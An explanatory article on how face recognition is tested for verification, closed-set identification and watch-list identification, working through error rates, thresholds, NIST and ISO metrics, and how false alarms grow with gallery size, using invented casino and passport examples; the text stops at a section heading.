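# Watch-list face identification and face verification: how each is tested, and what the tests say about privacy

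## What are verification, closed-set identification and watch-list identification?

Face recognition uses software to judge whether two images show the same person. Border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, police use it to identify people in photographs, and casinos use it to spot known cheats. The same software can do all of these tasks, but they go wrong in different ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that runs large public tests of the technology, distinguishes three tasks. Verification confirms a claimed identity. Closed-set identification finds a person who is certain to be in a database. Open-set identification searches for a person who may or may not be in the database. It is called watch-list identification when the database contains people being sought and most people who pass the camera are not in it.

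### From photograph to decision

At an automated passport gate, a camera photographs the traveller. The software finds the face (detection) and shifts, turns and scales it into a standard position (alignment). A neural network then converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. The software does the same with the photograph stored in the passport, then compares the two templates to produce a single number, the similarity score. A higher score means the two images are more likely to show the same person. If the score reaches a preset threshold (T), the system reports a match and the gate opens.

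In his slides *Face Recognition* (2026), the NIST scientist Patrick Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. An owner who worries most about impostors sets it high and accepts that the gate will turn away more genuine travellers.

Scores from different algorithms have no common scale. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2024 algorithm gave a score of 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm gave 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. A 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118, but failed to match the photographs. Templates also differ between developers. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found sizes from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, in proprietary formats that no other developer's software can read.

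A low score can come from two different people or from a bad photograph of one person, so NIST warns that the algorithms cannot be used to prove that two images show different people.

### Probes and galleries

The probe is the image that someone wants to check. The gallery is the set of enrolled faces that the software compares with the probe, and N is the number of people in the gallery. A watch list is one kind of gallery.

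A gallery entry does not have to include a name. Grother gives the example of a gallery containing a LinkedIn portrait of "Bob", a passenger on a particular flight, an unknown person seen in London on 7 July 2005, and the third face in a photograph from a royal wedding. A match gives the searcher whatever information the gallery's owner has attached to the picture, which may be a full identity or only a place and a date.

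A search is mated when the person in the probe is in the gallery, and non-mated when they are not. Testers know which kind each search is because they build the image sets, but operators in the field usually don't. *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) describes the standard arrangement, which has a gallery, a set of probes showing people in the gallery (in different photographs), and a set of probes showing people who are not in it. Leaving out the last set makes a test much easier to pass, because no one outside the gallery can then trigger a match.

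### The three tasks

The passport gate is a case of verification. By presenting the passport, the traveller claims to be its holder, and the system accepts or rejects that claim. It can err by admitting an impostor or by turning away the rightful holder, and the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, their overview of a large government test, Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) point out that it is easy to build a system that accepts every legitimate user, because it can simply accept everyone, impostors included. Verification also cannot name an unknown face, because somebody has to supply the name before the comparison starts.

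A university library that holds a photograph of every student could use closed-set identification to find out who a student is when she has lost her card. The software compares a new picture of her with the whole gallery, sorts the stored photographs by score, and shows the librarian the best one or the best few. The position of her own photograph in the sorted list is her rank. The only possible error is that other students' photographs score higher than hers and push it below the part of the list that the librarian reads. A false alarm about a stranger is impossible because closed-set identification assumes that everyone who comes to the desk is in the gallery.

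The assumption that the person is in the database suits testers better than it suits most users. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003), the full evaluation report, says that closed-set identification is modelled on police searches of an electronic mug book. But the 2011 chapter by three of the same researchers classes mug-book searching as open-set identification. The later classification seems right, because a detective with a still from a shop camera seldom knows whether the robber has ever been arrested.

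The casino is a watch-list case. In Grother's example, the gallery is the "Griffin Book", which lists 500 people who have cheated in casinos, and 10,000 visitors walk past the camera in a day. The question for each visitor is "do we know this face?" The 2003 overview phrases it from the visitor's side, as "Are you looking for me?" The software compares the visitor with everyone on the list. If the best score reaches the threshold, it raises an alarm and gives a name. Otherwise it raises no alarm, which is nearly always the correct output because few if any of the visitors are in the book.

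Three mistakes can now occur:

- A listed cheat walks in and no alarm sounds.
- A listed cheat walks in and the alarm sounds, but with the name of somebody else on the list, so that the guards pull the wrong file.
- A visitor who is not on the list sets off the alarm, and the guards stop a stranger.

Only watch-list identification allows all three errors. At the passport gate, the system checks the face against a single identity, so it cannot choose the wrong name. At the library desk, everybody is enrolled, so the system cannot mistake a stranger for someone enrolled, and it always returns a candidate, so it cannot miss someone by returning nothing. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* (Grother, Micheals and Phillips, 2003) formally treats both tasks as special cases of watch-list identification. Verification is a watch-list search with one person on the list, and closed-set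 identification is a watch-list search in which every probe has a match and no threshold applies.

Published results do not always separate the three mistakes. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*, an early US Army report (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996), used "missed recognition" both for failing to notice a listed person and for giving that person the wrong name. The difference might matter to a casino, because guards would still be alerted to a cheat identified under the wrong name, but not to one the system failed to notice.

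The tasks also differ in how people try to cheat them. An impostor at the gate wants a high score against someone else's photograph, which Grother calls spoofing. Evasion is the attempt to get a low score against a photograph of oneself, as a banned gambler would, and a hat or a turned head may help.

### Investigation mode and identification mode

A gallery search produces a ranked list of candidates, and the operator has to decide how much of it to look at. NIST calls the two main options investigation mode and identification mode. In investigation mode, the threshold is zero, and the system returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to review, whatever their scores. In identification mode, the system returns only candidates who score at or above a threshold greater than zero. Grother's slides show one search both ways, with eight candidates and a threshold of 3.0. The person in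 the search photograph is the candidate at rank 1.

| Rank | Score | Returned in investigation mode (T = 0) | Returned in identification mode (T = 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.142 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.998 | yes | no |
| 3 | 1.626 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.707 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.330 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.198 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.074 | yes | no |
| 8 | 0.016 | yes | no |

Identification mode works well here because it returns the right person without seven wrong ones for the reviewer to check. But the rank 2 candidate's score is only 0.002 below the threshold. If the right person had received that score and nobody had scored higher, the system would have returned an empty list. Investigation mode would still have put the right person first.

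If the photograph shows someone who is not in the gallery, investigation mode still returns the eight candidates the operator requested. NIST notes that every search for an unenrolled person in this mode yields false candidates. The list is therefore no evidence that the person is in the gallery, and avoiding a misidentification depends on a reviewer who can conclude that none of the eight is right.

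This difference determines where each mode can be used. A detective with one crime-scene photograph has time to review a list of candidates, but a casino cannot have a guard study eight faces for each of its thousands of visitors. A watch list therefore needs a high threshold. NIST expects a person to be involved in every investigative search, but in a watch-list search only after an alarm.

A system can search a whole gallery with a high threshold without being a watch list. NIST's comparison also covers such a system, used by a gym or a cruise ship to admit people by face without asking for a card. People who walk up to the gym door are implicitly claiming to be enrolled, and most of them are, so the usual correct output is one name, whereas people who walk past a watch-list camera are implicitly claiming not to be enrolled.

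### How watch lists entered US government testing

The Army researchers had tried a small version of the watch-list task in August 1994. Their gallery held 25 faces, and 204 of the 305 probe images were ordinary frontal photographs of people outside it. Phillips and colleagues designed this "false-alarm test" to model an airport or port of entry where officials watch for suspected terrorists who rarely appear. The government's later tests in the same series, through 2000, included no watch-list experiment.

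After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people asked why no computer had recognised two of the hijackers, Mohammad Atta and Abdulaziz Alomari, who appeared to be passing through security in a blurred frame from the airport in Portland. In *Biometrics and Post-9/11 Technostalgia*, Gates calls the idea that face recognition might have averted the attacks perhaps the most ambitious claim made at the time about biometrics (measuring bodily features to identify people). Senator Dianne Feinstein made a version of this claim on 14 November 2001, at a hearing published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Biometric Identifiers and the Modern Face of Terror* (2002). She said that authorities already had pictures of at least two hijackers as suspects, and that airport cameras had photographed them but were not connected to face recognition.

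Feinstein conceded in the same speech that the technology would not deter attackers whom officials did not know about. In Nextgov's *Facing the need for biometrics* (2001), an interviewee, Atkinson, similarly said that identity cards with a biometric check would not stop a "suicide sleeper" with a legal driving licence. These are limits of two different tasks. A card check is verification, which a hijacker travelling under his own name would pass. A watch list can catch him only if his photograph is already on it.

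Others doubted that the cameras would work even for listed people. The ACLU (2001), a civil liberties organisation, opposed airport face recognition that October because its flaws made it ineffective and gave a false sense of security. After a disappointing airport trial, The Independent quoted a spokeswoman for the vendor Visionics, who asked whether a system that caught nine of the 19 hijackers would have been a failure, when that might have stopped the plot. Her example assumes that all 19 were on the list. If only the two Feinstein mentioned were on it, a system with the same success rate would have caught about one.

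Settling this argument required measurements. The USA Patriot Act of October 2001 directed NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, and NIST and other agencies ran the Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 in accordance with it. Ten companies brought their systems to a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia, in July and August 2002, and the organisers tested watch lists of 25 to 3,000 people. Phillips and colleagues describe the result as the first in-depth analysis of watch-list identification for multiple face recognition systems. They credit a smaller 2002 study by Bone and Blackburn as the first public evaluation to report on the task in depth. NIST has included open-set searches in its vendor tests ever since.

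The watch-list photographs in the 2002 test were visa portraits, which staff at US consular offices had taken of cooperative applicants facing the lens against a plain background. So the test measured the task the public was arguing about, but on much easier pictures than those from airport cameras.

It was also designed for a particular user, an operator who has a list and can handle only so many alarms. Someone who wants to name a stranger they have photographed, or trace a medical scan to the person scanned, is in a different position. A threat model describes who an attacker is, what the attacker wants, knows and has, and how much an error would harm the attacker. For a patient person at a home computer, that harm may be almost nothing. Accuracy figures come from tests of one task for one kind of user, but people quote them in disputes about all the others. Does a system's result on one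 task allow any conclusion about how it will perform on another?

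## How are errors counted in each task?

The same similarity scores can be used to calculate a system's error rates on all three tasks. The rates can still differ widely, because some are based on single comparisons between two photographs and others on whole searches of a gallery.

In this invented example, a gallery holds one photograph each of three people, A, B and C. A tester takes one new photograph, called a probe, of each of them (a, b and c) and of two strangers who are not in the gallery (x and y). The software compares each of the five probes with each of the three gallery photographs, which gives 15 scores. The scores in bold come from comparing two photographs of the same person.

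| Probe | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (is A) | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| b (is B) | 0.60 | **0.50** | 0.10 |
| c (is C) | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.55** |
| x (stranger) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| y (stranger) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The new photograph of B looks more like A than like B's own gallery photograph, and the stranger x also looks rather like A.

### Comparing two photographs

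Verification has two error rates, one for each way of being wrong.

FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons that score below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects. At T = 0.5, all three bold scores pass (b only just), so the FNMR is 0. At T = 0.7, only a passes, so the FNMR is 2/3.

FMR(T) = different-person comparisons that score at or above T ÷ all different-person comparisons

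The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts. The two strangers provide six of these comparisons. At T = 0.5, one comparison (x against A) passes, so the FMR is 1/6. At T = 0.7, none passes, so the FMR is 0.

FMR depends on which people the tester pairs up. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) specifies pairs of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity. Random pairing would lower the FMR by adding many easy comparisons, such as a young woman with an old man.

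Many people call these rates the false accept rate (FAR) and the false reject rate (FRR). The international standard for biometric tests, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), reserves those names for whole transactions, which may include several attempts. The rates for a transaction can differ greatly from those for a single attempt. Suppose a passport gate allows three tries, each with an FNMR of 10% and an FMR of 0.1%. If the tries were independent, the gate would turn away one genuine traveller in 1,000 and admit about three impostors in 1,000. In practice they are not independent, since someone with a bad passport photograph will probably fail every time.

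### Searching a gallery

A search of a gallery needs separate counts for people who are in it and people who are not.

FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone at or above T ÷ all non-mated searches

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of strangers who set off an alarm. At T = 0.5, x sets one off and y does not, so FPIR is 1/2. At T = 0.7, neither does, so FPIR is 0. Only a stranger's highest score matters, because a search that returns ten wrong people still counts as one error.

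NIST also defines selectivity, the average number of wrong candidates returned per non-mated search. If the threshold in the example falls to 0.35, x still matches one gallery entry and y now matches two, so FPIR is 1 and selectivity is 1.5. An operator can use FPIR to predict how often a stranger will trigger an alarm, and selectivity to predict how many faces a reviewer will have to look at.

FNIR(N, R, T) = mated searches that do not return the right person within the top R ranks and at or above T ÷ all mated searches

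The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of enrolled people whom the search misses. R is the number of candidates a reviewer will examine. At a threshold of T = 0.5 and R = 1, the system finds a and c, but for b it ranks A first and B second, so FNIR is 1/3. At R = 2, the reviewer also sees B, and FNIR falls to 0. At T = 0.7, the search misses both b and c however long the list is, so FNIR is 2/3.

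FNIR at R = 1 counts a wrong name (b at T = 0.5) and a missing alarm (b at T = 0.7) as one miss each. NIST also counts a search as a miss if the software crashes or cannot find a face in the picture. That seems right for an operator, who misses the person in every case, but FNIR alone does not show what went wrong.

Detection and identification rate = 1 − FNIR(N, R, T)

The hit rate is the share of enrolled people whom the search finds within the allowed rank and at or above the threshold. Grother and colleagues used it as their main watch-list measure in 2003. NIST now prefers to publish miss rates, arguing that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. For example, a fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks small but doubles the number of people missed.

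CMC(N, R) = 1 − FNIR(N, R, 0)

The cumulative match characteristic is the share of enrolled people who appear among the top R candidates, whatever their scores. In the example, it is 2/3 at R = 1 and 1 at R = 2. Academic papers most often quote its value at R = 1, the rank-one success rate. This rate counts the weak hit on c (0.55) the same as the strong hit on a (0.90).

Grother and colleagues give tied candidates the average of the places that the tie covers, so a two-way tie for first place has rank 1.5 and fails the rank-one test. They do this because, if rank were one plus the number of people who score strictly higher, a broken algorithm that gave every pair the same score would put everybody at rank 1.

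The example gives these results at the two thresholds:

| Measure | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| FNMR | 0 | 2/3 |
| FMR (strangers' comparisons) | 1/6 | 0 |
| FPIR | 1/2 | 0 |
| FNIR at R = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Detection and identification rate at R = 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Rank-one success | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Raising the threshold stops the false alarm for x but makes the system miss c. Rank-one success stays at 2/3 because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the strangers' scores. It would be the same even if the strangers scored 0.99 against everybody. So a benchmark that publishes only rank-one success gives a watch-list operator no information about false alarms.

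### Counting comparisons and counting people

At T = 0.5, only one comparison involving a stranger is a false match, x against A, so the FMR is 1/6 and the FPIR is 1/2. Grother and colleagues use both rates in the same paper and write them with the same symbol. For verification, they divide the number of false matches by the product of the number of strangers and the gallery size. For the watch list, they divide the number of strangers whose best score reaches the threshold by the total number of strangers.

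The verification count treats each stranger as if they had claimed every identity in the gallery in turn, though a real impostor would usually claim only one. The paper defends this method as realistic unless the impostor already knows that they resemble somebody in the gallery. That exception could matter a lot. If x steals a passport at random from A, B or C, the chance of passing at T = 0.5 is 1/3. If x knows that they resemble A and steals A's passport, x is certain to pass.

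When the gallery is large, the two rates differ by many orders of magnitude. In one NIST example, 331,254 non-mated searches of a gallery of 26.1 million photographs require about 8.6 trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.0025, one non-mated search in 400 produces a false alarm. The corresponding FMR is about one in 10 billion. A vendor could quote the FMR and a critic the FPIR, though both rates are calculated from the same false alarms.

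### Why the watch list is the general case

These formulas are the basis for the claim that verification and closed-set identification are special cases of watch-list identification. Grother and colleagues get each one by removing part of the watch-list problem.

Suppose first that the list contains one person (N = 1), which makes the task verification. That person is always at rank 1, so the rank condition has no effect. The detection and identification rate is then the share of same-person comparisons at or above the threshold, or 1 − FNMR. A stranger's highest score is also their only score, so counting people gives the same result as counting comparisons, and FPIR equals FMR.

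In the example, at T = 0.5, a watch list containing only A has a false alarm rate of 1/2, since x triggers it and y does not. Lists containing only B or only C have false alarm rates of 0. The average of the three is 1/6, which equals the FMR in the table. The search also finds the person on each list, including B, who ranked second in the three-person search, so the average miss rate is 0, which equals the FNMR.

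If the tester keeps the full gallery and lowers the threshold until every score passes, only rank can cause a miss, and the detection and identification rate becomes the cumulative match characteristic. Every stranger would set off an alarm, so FPIR would be 1. A closed-set test has no strangers, so its FPIR would require dividing by zero and is undefined. Removing the strangers without lowering the threshold is not enough to produce the cumulative match characteristic. If the tester drops x and y but leaves the threshold at 0.7, the system still finds only one enrolled person in three, whereas rank-one success is two in three.

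A tester who keeps all the scores from a watch-list test can therefore work out the other two results as well, but a published FMR alone isn't enough to work out FPIR. If the six comparisons with strangers had produced two false matches, FMR would be 1/3. FPIR would be 1/2 if both false matches belonged to x, but 1 if x and y had one each.

The argument also requires that the score for two photographs not depend on who else is in the gallery, which isn't true of every system. The 2002 test let developers adjust ("normalize") a probe's scores after seeing how it scored against the whole gallery, and supply a different adjustment for each task. NIST notes that some later algorithms search an index or tree instead of making N separate comparisons, so the right person's score can depend on the other people enrolled. For such systems, a verification result may not describe the scores that a search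 would use.

### Older names and ISO terms

Much of the vocabulary has changed since 2003, and papers still mix the old and new terms.

| Older or informal name | ISO/IEC 19795-1 term |
|---|---|
| False alarm rate of a watch list | False-positive identification rate (FPIR) |
| Miss rate of a search | False-negative identification rate (FNIR) |
| Hit rate, or detection and identification rate | True-positive identification rate (TPIR) |
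| False accept rate, for a single comparison | False match rate (FMR) |
| False reject rate, for a single comparison | False non-match rate (FNMR) |
| Genuine and impostor comparisons | Mated and non-mated comparisons |
| Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) | Detection error trade-off (DET) |

The 2021 text of the standard incorrectly gave TPIR as 1 − FPIR. ISO/IEC issued a corrected version in September 2024 with the formula 1 − FNIR. In the example at T = 0.5 and R = 1, the uncorrected formula gives 1/2 and the corrected one gives 2/3.

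NIST and ISO/IEC also differ slightly on scores that exactly equal the threshold. NIST accepts a score "at or above" T, but ISO/IEC's definitions for searches require a score greater than T. The probe b scores exactly 0.5 against B, so at T = 0.5 and R = 2 the search finds B by NIST's rule but misses B by ISO/IEC's. This hardly matters when scores have many decimal places, but it could matter for a system that rounds its scores to whole numbers.

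### The error tradeoff curve

Each threshold gives one pair of error rates. Testers plot these pairs for a range of thresholds, with FNIR on the vertical axis and FPIR on the horizontal axis, to draw the error tradeoff curve. The threshold is lowest at the right-hand end, where there are few misses and many false alarms. As the threshold rises towards the left, misses increase and false alarms fall. For verification, testers draw the same kind of curve with FNMR and FMR.

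Some settings on a curve are bad choices. In the example with R = 1, a threshold of 0.6 stops as many strangers as 0.5 does (one of the two) but misses twice as many enrolled people.

Where to operate on the rest of the curve depends on the number of searches and who is available to check the results. NIST describes a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and has enough staff to review ten cases an hour. The office might set its threshold for an FPIR of 0.024, which would send about 240 honest applicants a day to the reviewers, enough to occupy them for 24 hours. A detective in a high-profile case might ask for 1,000 candidates and look at all of them, which puts the search at the far right of the curve. A watch list uses a high threshold, so it belongs near the left.

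The closed-set result is the point at the right-hand edge of the curve, where FPIR is 1. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues, 2022) plots curves for several neural networks on a gallery of 1,170 people. At the right-hand edge, the best network identified up to 90% of the enrolled people. When the threshold was set so that only one stranger in 1,000 caused a false alarm, every network identified fewer than 40%.

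A flat curve is good because the operator can cut false alarms a great deal while missing few more of the people sought. The curves for two algorithms can cross, so that one algorithm is better for the detective and the other for the casino. A ranking of algorithms is therefore valid only for the part of the curve where the tester compared them.

The axes are nearly always logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the rate by ten, because the useful false alarm rates are tiny. Rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 would fill only the first hundredth of an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, but they fill half of a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 1. Verification needs even more room at the low end. Grother shows an FMR axis that starts at one in a million, the rate Apple claims for Face ID, its system for unlocking phones.

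A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the example's result at T = 0.7, with no false alarms, would not appear on the chart. That result means little anyway, because a test with two strangers cannot measure any rate between 0 and 1/2. A tester needs at least tens of thousands of strangers to estimate a false alarm rate of one in 10,000.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

An operator has to choose the threshold before the next face arrives. NIST points out that a system usually runs at one threshold for everyone, because it cannot adjust itself to the person in the photograph. A tester who sees the scores before choosing a threshold has an unfair advantage. With the table of 15 scores, the tester could pick T = 0.66, just above x's best score, and announce that the system raises no false alarms, even though the next stranger might score 0.8 and cause a false alarm.

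de Freitas Pereira and colleagues measured how much this can flatter a result. They used photographs of faces turned to angles between full left profile and full right profile. They set a single threshold on photographs of 64 people, so that 0.1% of different-person comparisons matched, then applied it to 65 other people. Next they repeated the analysis in two ways that they consider wrong. In one, each angle had its own threshold, still chosen on the first group. In the other, each angle had a threshold chosen on the test group itself. Separate thresholds made the error rates drop drastically, and choosing them on the test group tended to lower the rates further. The networks and the photographs were the same throughout.

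The paper acknowledges that its research team made the mistake of using separate thresholds in an earlier evaluation. It also concedes that its open-set curves still have the other problem, because they were calculated entirely on the test faces, and it leaves a better method to future work. The figures of 90% and under 40% above come from those curves, so they are probably somewhat optimistic as predictions for a system in use.

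Whether to fix the false accept rate or the threshold depends on the comparison. Grother and colleagues compare algorithms at the same false accept rate, because algorithms with different score scales have no common threshold. But when they study one system across several groups of people, they fix the threshold and let both error rates vary, as they would in use. They did this for 23 separate populations of 800 people. Resetting the threshold for each population to get the same false accept rate would have hidden the differences in false matches that an operator using one threshold would see.

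### Equal error rate and accuracy on balanced pairs

Many papers summarise a system by its equal error rate, the value of FMR and FNMR at the threshold where the two are equal. This is convenient because it is a single number and nobody has to choose a threshold, but hardly anyone would run a system at that threshold. In the example, the two rates are equal at T = 0.5, where FMR is 1/6 and half of the strangers set off the watch-list alarm.

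In 2003, Grother and colleagues preferred to report results at a false accept rate of about 0.01, which they considered operationally realistic, and noted that the equal error rate is usually higher. NIST's *IREX 10*, a test of iris recognition that uses the same metrics, calls equal error rates "deprecated" because their thresholds are typically far from those used in practice. It fixes FPIR and compares algorithms by FNIR. de Freitas Pereira and colleagues based their thresholds on the equal error rate in an earlier study, then switched to an FMR of 0.1%. Grother now tracks progress in verification by FNMR at an FMR of one in a million, 10,000 times lower than the 2003 figure.

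Plain accuracy has a similar fault. A common kind of benchmark contains equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs and reports the share that the system gets right, which is 1 − (FMR + FNMR)/2. On the example's scores at T = 0.5, this is 11/12, or 92%. Yet at that threshold half of the strangers cause a false alarm, and the search ranks the wrong person first for one enrolled person in three. NIST makes this complaint about Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years a standard academic benchmark. It describes the benchmark's measure as essentially an equal error rate, and its task as easy at very high false match rates.

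Balanced pairs also differ greatly from the comparisons that a watch list makes. The casino with 500 listed cheats and 10,000 visitors a day makes five million comparisons a day, nearly all of them between different people. A system with an FMR and an FNMR of 1% each would be 99% accurate on balanced pairs, but at the casino it would produce an average of about five false matches per visitor. Measuring accuracy on the casino's real visitors would not help either, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right about almost all of them.

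### Keeping the strangers out of the gallery

To count false alarms, a tester needs people for whom any alarm is wrong. Grother and colleagues prefer that these people represent impostors with no access to the system. A "round-robin" evaluation, as they call it, saves effort by reusing the enrolled people and comparing each person with all the others. They object that this models an unusual impostor, someone who already has legitimate access and tries to get in again as somebody else. They also warn that the two kinds of impostor may produce different score distributions.

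In the example, the highest different-person score is 0.60 among the enrolled probes (b against A) and 0.65 among the strangers (x against A). A tester who used only the enrolled people would find an FMR of 0 at T = 0.62, but an operator who trusted that result would still stop x at the door.

Mislabelled photographs cause the opposite error. If a supposed stranger is in the gallery under another name, the system may correctly match the two photographs, and the tester will record a false alarm. These matches tend to score high, so raising the threshold removes few of them. NIST lists mislabelling, along with twins and other close relatives, among the reasons miss rates rise sharply at the left end of the curve. In NIST's test with 331,254 non-mated searches, an FPIR of one in 1,000 means about 331 false alarms, and 50 mislabelled people could account for 15% of them.

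## How do false matches grow with the gallery, and who receives them?

Each person an operator adds to a gallery is one more person a stranger might resemble. For most algorithms, a short formula converts the false match rate (FMR) of one comparison into the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of a whole search. The simplest form of the formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to cause a false match, which is far from true.

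### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Most algorithms search a gallery by comparing the probe with each of its N entries. A stranger then avoids a false alarm only if all N scores fall below the threshold. Each score does so with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that one false match makes another neither more nor less likely, all N scores stay below the threshold with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of a false alarm is the remainder:

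FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, a simpler version is nearly exact:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

Grother's slides and NIST's 2022 technical note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* both give the formula and this approximation. The table applies them to an FMR of one in a million.

| People in the gallery | N × FMR | FPIR | Alarms from 10,000 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 5 |
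| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | about 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 | about 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.63 | about 6,300 |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | over 0.9999 | practically 10,000 |

In the upper rows, a gallery with ten times as many people produces about ten times as many false alarms. The approximation fails in the lower rows, where 12 is the average number of gallery entries that each stranger falsely matches and is too large to be a probability.

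That average holds whether or not the comparisons are independent. But a stranger with several false matches counts only once towards FPIR, so N × FMR is an upper limit on FPIR. If the false matches cluster on a few people, such as those with blurred photographs, FPIR falls further below that limit.

An operator can also solve the formula for the FMR that a search requires. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a NIST study of how error rates differ between groups of people, puts the usual FMR target for verification between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. To keep false alarms to one per 100 searches of a gallery of a million people, the operator needs an FMR of one in 100 million, a thousandth of even the strictest of those verification targets.

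### The casino's five false alarms

Grother calculates the false alarms for the casino with 500 listed cheats and 10,000 visitors a day, assuming an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is 500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005, or one false alarm per 2,000 visitors, so the casino can expect five a day.

Smaller lists produce fewer false alarms. Grother and colleagues mention a news report about football games where software checked some 21,000 spectators against a list of about 50 people. At the same FMR, that would produce about one false alarm per game.

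Five false alarms a day is probably manageable for a casino that has guards on duty. But a guard who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, and FPIR doesn't answer that. The answer also depends on how many listed people turn up:

share of alarms that are right = listed people caught ÷ (listed people caught + false alarms)

Suppose one listed cheat visits each day and the system catches 95% of them. On an average day, it raises 0.95 correct alarms and 5 false ones. Only about 16% of its alarms (0.95 ÷ 5.95) are therefore correct, and the rest are for innocent visitors, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent visitor in 2,000.

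| Listed people who visit | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten days | 0.095 | 5 | 2% |
| One a day | 0.95 | 5 | 16% |
| Ten a day | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |

The software and threshold are the same in every row, so a vendor cannot promise that a given share of alarms will be correct unless it knows how often listed people visit.

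If the casino lists 5,000 people instead of 500, it gets 50 false alarms a day. If ten listed people then visit each day instead of one, it also gets 9.5 correct alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct stays at 16%. The share falls if the added people are less likely to visit than those already listed, which seems likely where an operator starts with local offenders and then adds people from far away.

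### What a stricter threshold costs

The casino can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. At an FMR of one in 10 million, it would get one false alarm every two days. If the system still caught 95% of listed visitors, about two in three alarms would be correct. If the hit rate fell to 80%, 62% of alarms would still be correct, but the casino would miss one listed visitor in five instead of one in 20.

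Those hit rates are invented, but NIST has measured the tradeoff on police mugshots. It used a gallery of 12 million people and set the threshold so that one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery gave a false positive. At that threshold, the NEC-3 algorithm missed 7.9% of the enrolled people it searched for. NEC-3 was the best of the nine leading algorithms compared, and all but two missed more than 10%.

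The miss rate also rises unevenly as the threshold gets stricter. NEC-3's miss rate hardly changed until the threshold allowed only about one false alarm in 400 non-mated searches, and then it rose quickly. Grother and colleagues report that the miss rate of another algorithm, imperial_000, reached 50% at one false alarm in 10,000 such searches. The galleries in that test held between 1 million and 1.6 million people aged 20 to 40.

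Misses rise so steeply because twins and other lookalikes score as high as genuine matches from old or poor photographs. A threshold that rejects a twin therefore also rejects somebody whose photograph is 15 years old.

A casino's list is thousands of times smaller than these galleries, so an ordinary algorithm can use a much lower threshold. This makes the casino's task easier than the mugshot figures suggest. But the casino's cameras will rarely get pictures as good as mugshots, which makes the task harder, and the formula cannot show which effect is larger.

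### Algorithms that do not follow the formula

In its 2022 note, NIST says that most search algorithms make N separate comparisons, but a "significant minority" do not. Some of that minority search an index to save time, but Grother and colleagues warn that this does not reduce false positives by itself, because they still search for the most similar entries.

Other algorithms adjust a probe's scores based on how it scored against the rest of the gallery. NIST's *Annex 17* (2019) notes that larger galleries tend to return higher scores for strangers because they contain more similar people. A stranger's lower-ranked scores therefore rise along with the top one, which makes the adjustment possible.

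In a simple version of the adjustment, the software subtracts the average of the next 50 scores from the top score. The numbers here are invented:

| Search | Top score | Average of next 50 | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, gallery of 1.6 million | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Stranger, gallery of 12 million | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Enrolled person, gallery of 12 million | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

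With a threshold of 0.65 on the unadjusted scores, the stranger sets off an alarm in the larger gallery but not in the smaller one. After the adjustment, the stranger gets the same low score in both, and the enrolled person's score is still clearly higher. Commercial methods are presumably more elaborate, but their purpose is also to keep strangers' highest scores from rising as the gallery grows.

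Grother and colleagues name six developers with algorithms whose FPIR was roughly independent of gallery size: Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. Idemia has publicly described its method. A constant FPIR need not reduce accuracy, since NEC's NEC-3 algorithm was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested.

For these algorithms, a forecast based on one-to-one results can be much too high or much too low. Suppose one of them has an FPIR of 0.002 on a gallery of a million people. The linear rule predicts 0.024 for 12 million, but the actual figure would stay near 0.002. For the casino's list of 500, the rule predicts one false alarm every 100 days. If FPIR stayed constant even for a list that small, the casino would get 20 a day.

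We don't know whether it stays constant that far down, because the published comparison used galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million. NIST advises measuring such algorithms by running actual searches. Its note links to example results for sensetime_006, which follows the linear rule, and nec_005, which does not.

### When there is more than one false match rate

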